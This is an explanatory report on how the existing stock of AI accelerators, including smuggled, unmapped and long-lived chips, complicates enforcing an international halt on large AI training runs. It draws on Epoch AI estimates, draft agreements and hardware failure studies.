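# The existing stock of AI chips and gaming GPUs as a problem for enforcing a halt on AI training

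## Why chips already sold matter to a halt on AI training

A halt on AI training is an enforced ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, meant to last for years or decades. Researchers who think that advanced AI could cause human extinction have drafted several international agreements to establish such a halt. Most of these drafts rely on controlling hardware, because building a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. A government can order a chip factory to stop production, but the owners of chips already shipped can go on training models with them for as long as the chips work. By the end of 2025, the chips already shipped had the combined computing power of about 20 million units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, according to the research group Epoch AI.

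### How to calculate training compute

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip used for most AI work) to train, while a few GPUs can run it. This is why a halt targets training, and why it has to come early, because once copies of a dangerous model exist, a handful of leftover chips is enough to use it.

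The chips that matter most are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Manufacturers build them for the arithmetic of AI and sell them for data centers. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, and manufacturers rate a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. The rate depends on precision, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*) and at about half that in 16-bit.

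The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak computing rate divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

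No real workload reaches the peak rate either. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization, and for training language models it typically falls between 20% and 60%, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They give the formula that most of the later arithmetic depends on:

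training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

You can also calculate the same total from the number of parameters in the model and the amount of data that goes through it. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation, partly because an outsider can apply it without learning a developer's trade secrets. The hardware formula is also useful for policing a halt because it works for a model nobody has seen. An enforcer can use it to calculate an upper limit on what someone could have trained with a given number of chips in a given time.

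*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 16 H100s running in 8-bit precision at 50% utilization, settings it calls "realistic but optimistic". Together the chips perform 16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per day. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Both times double in 16-bit precision, and they are 2.5 times as long if utilization is 20% instead of 50%.

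Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The 16 chips would need 76 years to do that much computation.

A halt changes the time factor in the formula most. Developers of leading models usually train for two to four months, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. A company in a race has good reason not to wait longer, but someone evading a ban that may last decades has much less reason to hurry. A two-year run on a small cluster would make little commercial sense, but under a ban it is at least worth worrying about.

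### Why the proposals regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), the standard account, lists four properties that make computing hardware useful for regulating AI. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that can be kept from someone. They are quantifiable because anyone can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating several key steps. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Unlike an H100 chip, a model's weights can be copied onto a disk. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

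Some of these properties are lost once a chip is sold. Chips are easy to count on a factory line, and the factory's few customers are easy to identify. Three years later, the same chip may have been resold or may be in a small server room, and someone has to find it before it can be counted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate and monitor.

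The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. They published it in November 2025. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, and it sorts training runs by size:

| Total training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
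| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. People may keep running those models. To enforce the limits, member states would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how owners use them. Every cluster above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The draft acknowledges that no government is ready to sign it.

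The prohibited level is strict, slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that set a prohibited level: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. With the settings in the example above, 1,000 H100s pass 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days but need 32 years to pass 10^27. A looser limit makes cheating with leftover hardware much harder, but only because it legalizes most of the training that cheats would have done. That is a gain only if models trained within that limit are safe.

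### Stock and flow

The argument against tracking down chips already sold is that factories are adding new ones at a rapidly growing rate. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. If that growth continues, today's chips will be a small share of the total within a few years. A regime that tracked every new chip from the factory would therefore soon cover nearly all AI computing power, without a long and intrusive search for old chips.

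Chips are also easiest to control when they are being made. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on training, suggested that inspectors could learn the total number of cutting-edge chips by watching the production lines at advanced factories. Barnett, who wants existing chips tracked as well, agrees that new production is considerably easier to follow than chips already sold.

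Scher and colleagues answer that danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever fraction of the total they are. A thousand H100s are about one part in 20,000 of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grew tenfold, they would be one part in 200,000 but would still pass the draft's prohibited level in under twelve days. A share is the right measure for judging who leads a race, but not for enforcing a rule that a single hidden cluster can break.

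The growth argument has a second weakness: it assumes that factories keep running and that their monitored output far exceeds the stock of old chips. Many supporters of a halt want to stop production, at least wherever inspectors cannot track it. If production stops everywhere, the old stock is all the AI hardware in the world.

Some people favor production controls for a reason unrelated to growth. In the forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) calls for a full halt on making and selling new accelerators for training clusters because it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a fab is a chip factory). Harpaz concedes that existing stockpiles might be enough for dangerous training runs, but argues that a freeze would at least cap the size of future runs, give governments a stronger negotiating position, and hold back open-source developers,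 who depend on buying chips.

A freeze on chip production would cap the computing power available for training, but probably at quite a high level. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. A government that gathered a larger share into one project could, without any new chips, train at a scale none of those companies had reached, though it would have to build the data centers and networks to connect the chips. A freeze therefore makes sense as a way to stop the problem growing, but it can't halt training on its own.

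Controls on existing chips and controls on new production help each other. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. But if governments control new production, they have to search only once, when the agreement starts, rather than indefinitely, because no more chips can leak out afterwards.

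Scher and colleagues note that some published plans leave out existing chips, while others rely on the unstated assumption that someone has found these chips, such as plans that involve fitting old chips with monitoring devices.

Known chips pose a problem too. Breakout time is the time a state would need to train a prohibited model after abandoning the halt, and it can be very short if the state still has its data centers. A site with 100,000 H100s, at the settings used above, passes 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and 10^27 in about four months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to step in. They are betting that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the halt can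 compensate for the shorter breakout time.

### States, companies and individuals

The difficulty also depends on who holds the chips. A state is the hardest case, because it controls the police and records that a search relies on. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open military data centers to foreign inspectors. Even an honest state has trouble convincing its rivals that it is hiding nothing. Scher and colleagues reject a system of voluntary declarations because they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is holding chips back.

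Companies hold many chips but have less power to conceal them. Their government can demand a report, check it against the seller's records, interview the technicians who built the data center, and send in the police. Smuggled chips are the exception, because records of their sale may be missing.

Individuals are a much smaller worry. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few people own that many. With one H100, a person would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Shavit suggested leaving individual buyers out of the monitoring system so long as they held only a small fraction of all chips. This test has the same flaw as the earlier one based on share, because a small fraction of a very large stock can still be thousands of chips. The exemption is safe only while the owners cannot combine their chips, either by gathering them in one place or by training a single model across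 many sites.

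## How many AI accelerators exist and where they are

By early December 2026, manufacturers had probably sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of 46 to 50 million H100s, by extrapolation. Chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they ship, and the best public totals are Epoch AI's estimates. These are good enough to show who holds most of the chips but far too rough to show whether a few thousand are missing, which would be enough to break the strictest proposed limit.

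### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate how many AI chips have been sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, its researchers start with the revenue the company reports for AI computing each quarter. They split it among chip models, using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divide each model's share by its estimated average price.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database gives enough detail for a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue. About 80% of it came from the H100 and an updated version, the H200, at an average price of about $28,000. Dividing that 80% by the average price gives 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI calculates sales quarter by quarter, which accounts for a newer generation arriving late in the year, and gets 2.7 million for 2024.

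Other manufacturers reveal less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and divides it by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on a volume that Amazon disclosed. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates and warns against taking the resulting error ranges too literally.

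Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's shipments has had one good check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. They are close for an outsider's estimates, but the undercount of about 500,000 Blackwell chips alone amounts to more than a million H100e.

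Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction from the middle. Its revisions have sometimes been as large. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's capacity by 36% in January 2026, according to its *Changelog*. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million to account for Amazon's disclosure. It had earlier noted in the database that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million.

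Manufacturers such as Nvidia know how many chips they have sold, so a government could remove most of the uncertainty about how many exist by ordering them to hand over their sales records. Those records can't establish where the chips are now.

Epoch AI also leaves out some hardware. Its Nvidia data begin in 2022, Google's in 2023 and most other companies' in 2024, so the A100s (the H100's predecessor) that Nvidia shipped in 2020 and 2021 are missing. Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s from 2022 onwards, which amount to only about 280,000 H100e. The database also omits smaller manufacturers, chips for self-driving cars and all gaming GPUs. It does not subtract retired chips, which pushes its total up. The old chips barely affect the total either way, but a search for leftover hardware would still have to include them.

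### Bringing the total up to date

The commonly quoted figure of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) is for the end of 2025 and is well out of date. Epoch AI last updated its sales database on November 24, 2026, and its *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter.

Epoch AI's totals rose from about 16 million H100e to 20 million during the last quarter of 2025, which means sales of about 4 million. Voronoi's data graphic *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives about 4.5 million for the same quarter. If sales grew 26% a quarter starting from either figure, 26 to 30 million H100e were sold in 2026 through early December, bringing the total to 46 to 50 million.

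Growth may have been slower than this. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, although they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales had stayed flat all year, the total would be about 35 million. But the latest data for Google's chips fit the faster trend. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Voronoi's figure for Google three quarters earlier, a growth rate of roughly 2.6 times a year. Given this uncertainty about growth and Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 million.

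Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of physical chips at roughly 20 million by late 2025, which matches the H100e total only by coincidence. Nvidia made about half of those chips, which had about two-thirds of the computing power. Anyone taking a census has to find individual chips, and some have far more computing power than others. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a model it weakened for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Together they amount to about 220,000 H100e, the same computing power as fewer than 90,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s.

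### Chips sold and chips installed

Some chips in the sales total are not yet running. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the data center has to install it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if this process takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

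If the lag is still one quarter, 37 to 39 million H100e would be in operation today, and around 10 million more would be in warehouses, in assembly plants or on the way to a data center. The number not yet in operation could be smaller, because installation seems to be getting faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

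This lag is a fairly serious problem for a halt, though it matters little for ordinary forecasts of AI progress. A search that covered only working data centers could miss a fifth of the world's chips on the day the agreement began, and those chips would be boxed up and easy to move. Manufacturers also have unsold stock, which Epoch AI's headline figures do not include.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

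Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The figures for China come from a different place. chipbriefing, in *Weekly*, a newsletter, quotes a New York Times article that puts Chinese companies' holdings at roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Taking these numbers together, and subtracting what is known from the total, gives a rough breakdown:

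| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100e sold |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million |
| Meta | about 2.3 million |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 7 million |
| Chinese companies | about 1.2 million |
| xAI | about 0.6 million |
| Everyone else | about 4 million |

A halt would be easier to enforce because the five American companies at the top of this table could account for most of the world's AI chips from their own records, and one government has jurisdiction over all five.

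The owners in the last row are harder to identify, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership describes who they probably are. The most important group is smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and there are at least dozens of others. The row also includes businesses that buy their own chips, often to keep their data private, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories. Some of the chips are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of the hardware.

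Most of the companies that train the best-known models don't appear in the table. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and Anthropic probably used more than a million, but both rent nearly all of this computing power from cloud companies. xAI owns its chips, but agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

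A registry of chip owners would show where the chips are, but often not who is training what on them. Rental contracts are frequently secret and can change much faster than the data centers themselves. An inspector who wanted to know what a cluster was being used for would also need the owner's customer list.

### Which countries the chips are in

Ownership is only a rough guide to location, because an American company can put its chips in Malaysia or Norway. Epoch AI estimates location separately, using customs records and domestic production figures. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

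That leaves about 18% for everywhere else. If the shares still hold, that 18% is 8 or 9 million H100e, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025. An agreement between the US and China would cover the great majority of chips, but a third country outside it could have plenty of hardware.

The 10% figure for China is the least reliable. Huawei's accelerators come from a separate supply chain and reach Chinese buyers without crossing a border, so they don't appear in import records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had nominally overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Huawei sold an estimated 530,000 H100e in 2025, a figure based on analysts' judgment rather than published revenue.

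Independent researchers can't see Chinese data centers very well either. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted AI clusters by country using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 large sites Epoch AI has mapped are in China, and attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the Chinese sites Epoch AI has studied, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have few giant sites, or it may have several that outside researchers haven't found.

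### Large sites and small clusters

The largest data centers are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centers describes how researchers find them. They follow up news reports and company announcements, then look at satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. In the United States, they can often check the result against air quality permits, which diesel generators usually need. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the chips draw, and use that to estimate how many chips there are.

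Using these methods, a small research group with no legal powers had mapped 86 sites by September 2026 and estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3 it estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

About half of the world's capacity is missing from Epoch AI's map because Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and looks for the largest ones first. The five big American companies own about 71% of all capacity, so even if they owned every mapped chip, they would have another 25% of the world total at unmapped sites. A government could find those chips by asking the companies where they are.

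Capacity is also very uneven among the mapped sites. Epoch AI lists about 40 that were operating in early June 2026, with 7.6 million H100e between them. The ten largest held 4.4 million, or nearly 60%. Meta's Prometheus, then the biggest, had 760,000. The smallest, in Sines, Portugal, had 32,000. That is still 2,000 times the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require a cluster to be in a declared facility.

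Below that size, public data quickly become sparse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued AI clusters from public reports, and its dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025. Epoch AI's database of clusters now has more than 500 entries, while the 86 mapped sites hold 44% of total capacity. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the dates differ and companies built many of the biggest sites in between, but they fit a very skewed distribution in which a few dozen sites hold a large part of the capacity and hundreds of ordinary clusters add fairly little.

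Because of this skew, inspectors could cover perhaps half of the world's AI computing power by visiting a hundred sites, but those sites would be only a tiny fraction of the places where someone could break the rules. Nobody knows how many clusters have between 16 and 10,000 H100e. If just 1% of today's stock sat in clusters of 1,000 H100e each, there would be nearly 500 of them, and each could pass 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

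Epoch AI says that it may be missing many data centers that use less than 100 megawatts, but such sites can still hold a lot of computing power. A 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's B200s has roughly 100,000 H100e. Some large data centers are also hard to recognize from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI notes that it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Ten thousand Trainium2 chips amount to about 6,700 H100e, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two days at the settings used earlier.

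Newer hardware is making clusters at the bottom end physically smaller. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, which cost around $3 million each and have the computing power of about 180 H100s. At the same settings, one rack would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two months. A draft rule framed around clusters would therefore have to track single racks of this generation of chips.

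### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved a large number there. The smuggling is a useful test for a halt because it shows how much hardware can disappear from official records even when a powerful government is trying to prevent it.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Nvidia sold these chips before they were smuggled, so the sales total already includes them. Most are probably counted in the table's last row, under other owners.

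Epoch AI draws its evidence on diverted chips mainly from public indictments and press reports, which cover only the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists discover. Estimating the total requires guessing what share of smuggling they discover, which helps explain why the top of the estimated range is more than five times the bottom.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk both arrived at somewhat lower estimates than Epoch AI. The three estimates are broadly consistent, since Epoch AI's median falls well within the other two ranges and their medians fall within Epoch AI's range. But all three groups rely on a fairly small amount of public evidence, so their agreement is only modest support for the estimates.

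In one place, 660,000 H100e could pass 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit among the published proposals, in about 18 days. As far as anyone knows, the smuggled chips are not in one place. But the low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, and they cover only one much-studied route into one country.

Smuggling estimates also cover only hardware that enters China. Current US rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in data centers abroad, with some restrictions. Those chips are easier to find than smuggled ones because a cloud company keeps them in a known building.

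### Military sites, universities and resold chips

Some legally acquired chips are hard to locate. Epoch AI's ownership data has no separate category for military and intelligence agencies. If an agency buys Nvidia chips, the sales total includes them because it starts from Nvidia's revenue, but an outside researcher cannot tell which building they went to. A satellite can detect a large military data center by its cooling equipment as easily as a commercial one, but it would not detect a few racks inside an existing base.

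Universities are less secretive, and their clusters are usually small compared with a commercial data center. But each has its own purchasing office and server rooms, so counting their chips means contacting many institutions to account for a small share of the total.

Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using manufacturers' and analysts' reports of major purchases, which are a good record of who bought a chip new. When a chip is resold, the world total stays the same but the ownership record becomes wrong. This error is minor while most of the stock is less than two years old and still with its first buyer. It will grow as the big cloud companies replace their older chips and start selling them, and after a halt on production, second-hand chips would be the only ones left to buy.

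## How long the chips remain usable

Most of today's AI accelerators would probably still work ten years into a halt. The best long-run evidence suggests that 3% or 4% of chips are lost each year, which would leave between two-thirds and three-quarters of them after a decade. Estimates for 20 years are much weaker, because nobody has run a large group of accelerators for nearly that long.

### Physical, economic and practical lifetimes

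A chip's physical lifetime ends when it fails and nobody can repair it. Its economic lifetime usually ends sooner, when a newer chip does the same work so much more cheaply that running the old one wastes money. Its practical lifetime ends when the owner can no longer get the spare parts, repair skills or drivers (the software a computer uses to control the chip) needed to keep it running.

Estimates that chips last a few years often refer to their economic lifetime. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. For designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the longest was 4.5 years. Developers of less demanding models used some designs for up to 6.5 years.

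Developers moved on from older chips because better ones had arrived. Goedecke estimates in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that Nvidia's B100 draws roughly twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A company with a limited electricity supply can therefore get about 2.5 times as much computation by replacing working A100s with B100s.

A halt on new AI chips would remove the newer chip from this comparison, so the owner would only have to consider whether an old chip earned more than it cost to run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data center's total power draw at roughly twice that of its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 at full power would cost about $1,200 a year, compared with roughly $25,000 to $30,000 for the chip when new. With no replacement on sale, most owners would keep such a chip until it broke,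 and then try to fix it.

If governments allowed monitored production to continue, old chips would still become obsolete, and their owners would sell them cheaply. That would not help enforcement, because someone evading the halt could still train on obsolete chips, using more electricity and time. Old chips stop being a problem only when they fail or become impractical to use.

### What breaks

Bits in an accelerator's memory sometimes flip by accident. Error-correcting codes repair a single flipped bit automatically, but when two bits flip in the same piece of data, the chip can detect the error but not correct it. Nvidia GPUs of the A100's generation respond to these double-bit errors by swapping the faulty row of memory for a spare one. They can do this up to 512 times, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), whereas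 earlier generations could retire only 64 pages of memory. If the affected part of the memory has no spare rows left, an A100 or H100 can mark the bad address as unusable and keep running.

Power reaches the processor through small, cheap components on the circuit board, and one bad resistor can disable a board worth thousands of dollars. Changes in temperature also strain solder joints and connectors, because metal expands as it heats and contracts as it cools. After enough cycles, a contact can crack or work loose, and the server can no longer communicate with the chip, though the chip itself may be undamaged.

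Fans and pumps also wear out. They are easy to replace, but an unnoticed cooling failure can do lasting harm because heat speeds up many other kinds of damage.

A chip can also give wrong answers without reporting an error. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) warns that these silent errors often go undetected. They could spoil part of a training run before anyone noticed. To check a suspect chip, an operator can run the same calculation on it and on a second chip and compare the results, though this takes some computing time.

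### Why most faults do not kill a chip

The most widely quoted failure figures for the H100 come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. A breakdown posted under Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* also includes six cases of silent data corruption. Many of the other interruptions were unrelated to the GPUs, including 54 caused by software bugs.

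A large run stops so often because its chips combine their results after every step, so a single unresponsive chip holds up thousands of others. The operators then restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Often they only have to reset the unresponsive chip, or replace it and test it later. Lockwood, in notes on the reliability of large computing systems, reports that Meta's run was still active 90% of the time.

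Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related interruptions during the run, which added up to about 2,400 chip-years. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 11% a year. This is an upper limit on losses during the run, because it counts chips that only needed a reset as destroyed. Counting only faulty GPUs and memory gives 9% a year, which people have since cited as the "failure rate" of AI chips in general.

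Errors can far outnumber dead chips, as they did on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui and colleagues studied its logs from January 2022 to May 2024. The 848 GPUs of the A100's generation produced 63,253 errors, an average of about 75 each. Only six of those GPUs had a double-bit memory error, and only four failed to replace a faulty row of memory, mostly while the machine was still in testing. One GPU accounted for 99% of the most common type of error. A fault of this type once continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

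Delta's most fragile component was a small control processor on each GPU that handles tasks for the driver. When it stopped responding, staff had to reset the GPU or reboot its server. One recovery took 23 hours, though the loss was mostly working time rather than hardware. Each server was available about 99.5% of the time.

Six GPUs out of 848 in 2.3 years is 0.3% a year, but this counts only one way a chip can fail. Delta's A100s were also busy only about half the time, so chips in a commercial data center may wear faster. Other recent research covers more machines but not a much longer period. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) reviews earlier failure studies, including one that covered 150 million GPU-hours (about 17,000 GPU-years) on two clusters. Those data span only 11 months, which is too short to show how chips age.

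Someone training in secret could also tolerate a much less reliable cluster than Meta's. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* models the time that a run loses to saving checkpoints and to repeating work after a failure. With the best schedule for saving, the model reduces to:

share of time lost = √(2 × time to save × number of chips × failure rate per chip)

A training run on 1,000 chips that takes one minute to save a checkpoint and has one failure per 50,000 chip-hours would lose 2.6% of its time to saving checkpoints and redoing lost work. If the chips were old and failed ten times as often, it would lose about 8%. These figures leave out the time needed to restart after each failure, but unreliable chips would be a nuisance to an evader well before they were useless.

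### Evidence from the Titan supercomputer

The best evidence on how GPUs age comes from Titan, a supercomputer in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 and used 18,688 GPUs at a time. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined service by its GPUs.

GPUs in the Titan supercomputer started failing in an unexpected way in 2016. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces this to silver sulfide corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board. The failures were more common where heat built up and where the scheduling software sent more work.

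*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the records of 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 from memory errors and 1,127 from lost connections. Very few of the GPUs installed later failed. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a loss of about 4% a year, in a machine with a serious component fault.

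The true failure rate may have been somewhat higher. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, far more than failures alone would explain, so the laboratory apparently removed thousands of working boards, some of which might have failed soon afterwards.

Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) found more failures among the GPUs at the top. Goedecke read survival rates off a chart in the original study. In the bottom third of the cabinets, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the coolest positions there and above 60% in the warmest, equivalent to losses of at most 1.7% and 8% a year. An evader who can wait could run chips cooler and less intensively than a commercial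 data center does, and might lose fewer of them.

### The dispute over depreciation

Investors also care how long chips last because it affects depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if the company expects six years of use, and $10,000 a year if it expects three. A cloud company that assumes longer lifetimes therefore reports higher profits in the early years.

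Critics of the industry's assumptions, including the investor Michael Burry, put the realistic lifespan of AI chips at two or three years, SpaceDaily reported in late 2025. Nvidia had defended an estimate of four to six years in an unusual public statement that November, citing real-world evidence and usage trends. Epoch AI gives a typical range of three to six years.

Much of the critics' case concerns the chips' economic lifetime. The report quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that after the Blackwell generation arrived, the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, were fine in "not many" circumstances. His remark may justify writing chips off faster, but it isn't evidence that they break. For physical failure, the report cites the 9% figure from Meta's run, which is weak evidence of how many chips Meta had to throw away.

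The popular claim that GPUs last "three years at most" under heavy use has even weaker support. Goedecke traced it to a social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an unnamed Google architect, who was probably giving a paid interview.

Goedecke also collected examples of chips that stayed in use for years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that it had never retired an A100 server, though Nvidia had started making A100s in 2020, and customers can still rent them. Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Summit, the supercomputer that succeeded Titan, had more than 27,000 V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. A commenter on the forum Hacker News claimed that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4% a year.

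This evidence is weaker than a survival study. The companies have an interest in claiming long lifetimes, and Goedecke concedes that Amazon could be replacing broken A100s from a stock of unused ones. But a large number of six-year-old chips in commercial service is hard to reconcile with a physical lifespan of two or three years.

### How many chips would survive a long halt

If the same share of the surviving chips fails every year, a simple formula gives the number left:

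chips remaining = chips at the start × (1 − annual loss rate)^years

| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 23 years |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% | 17 years |
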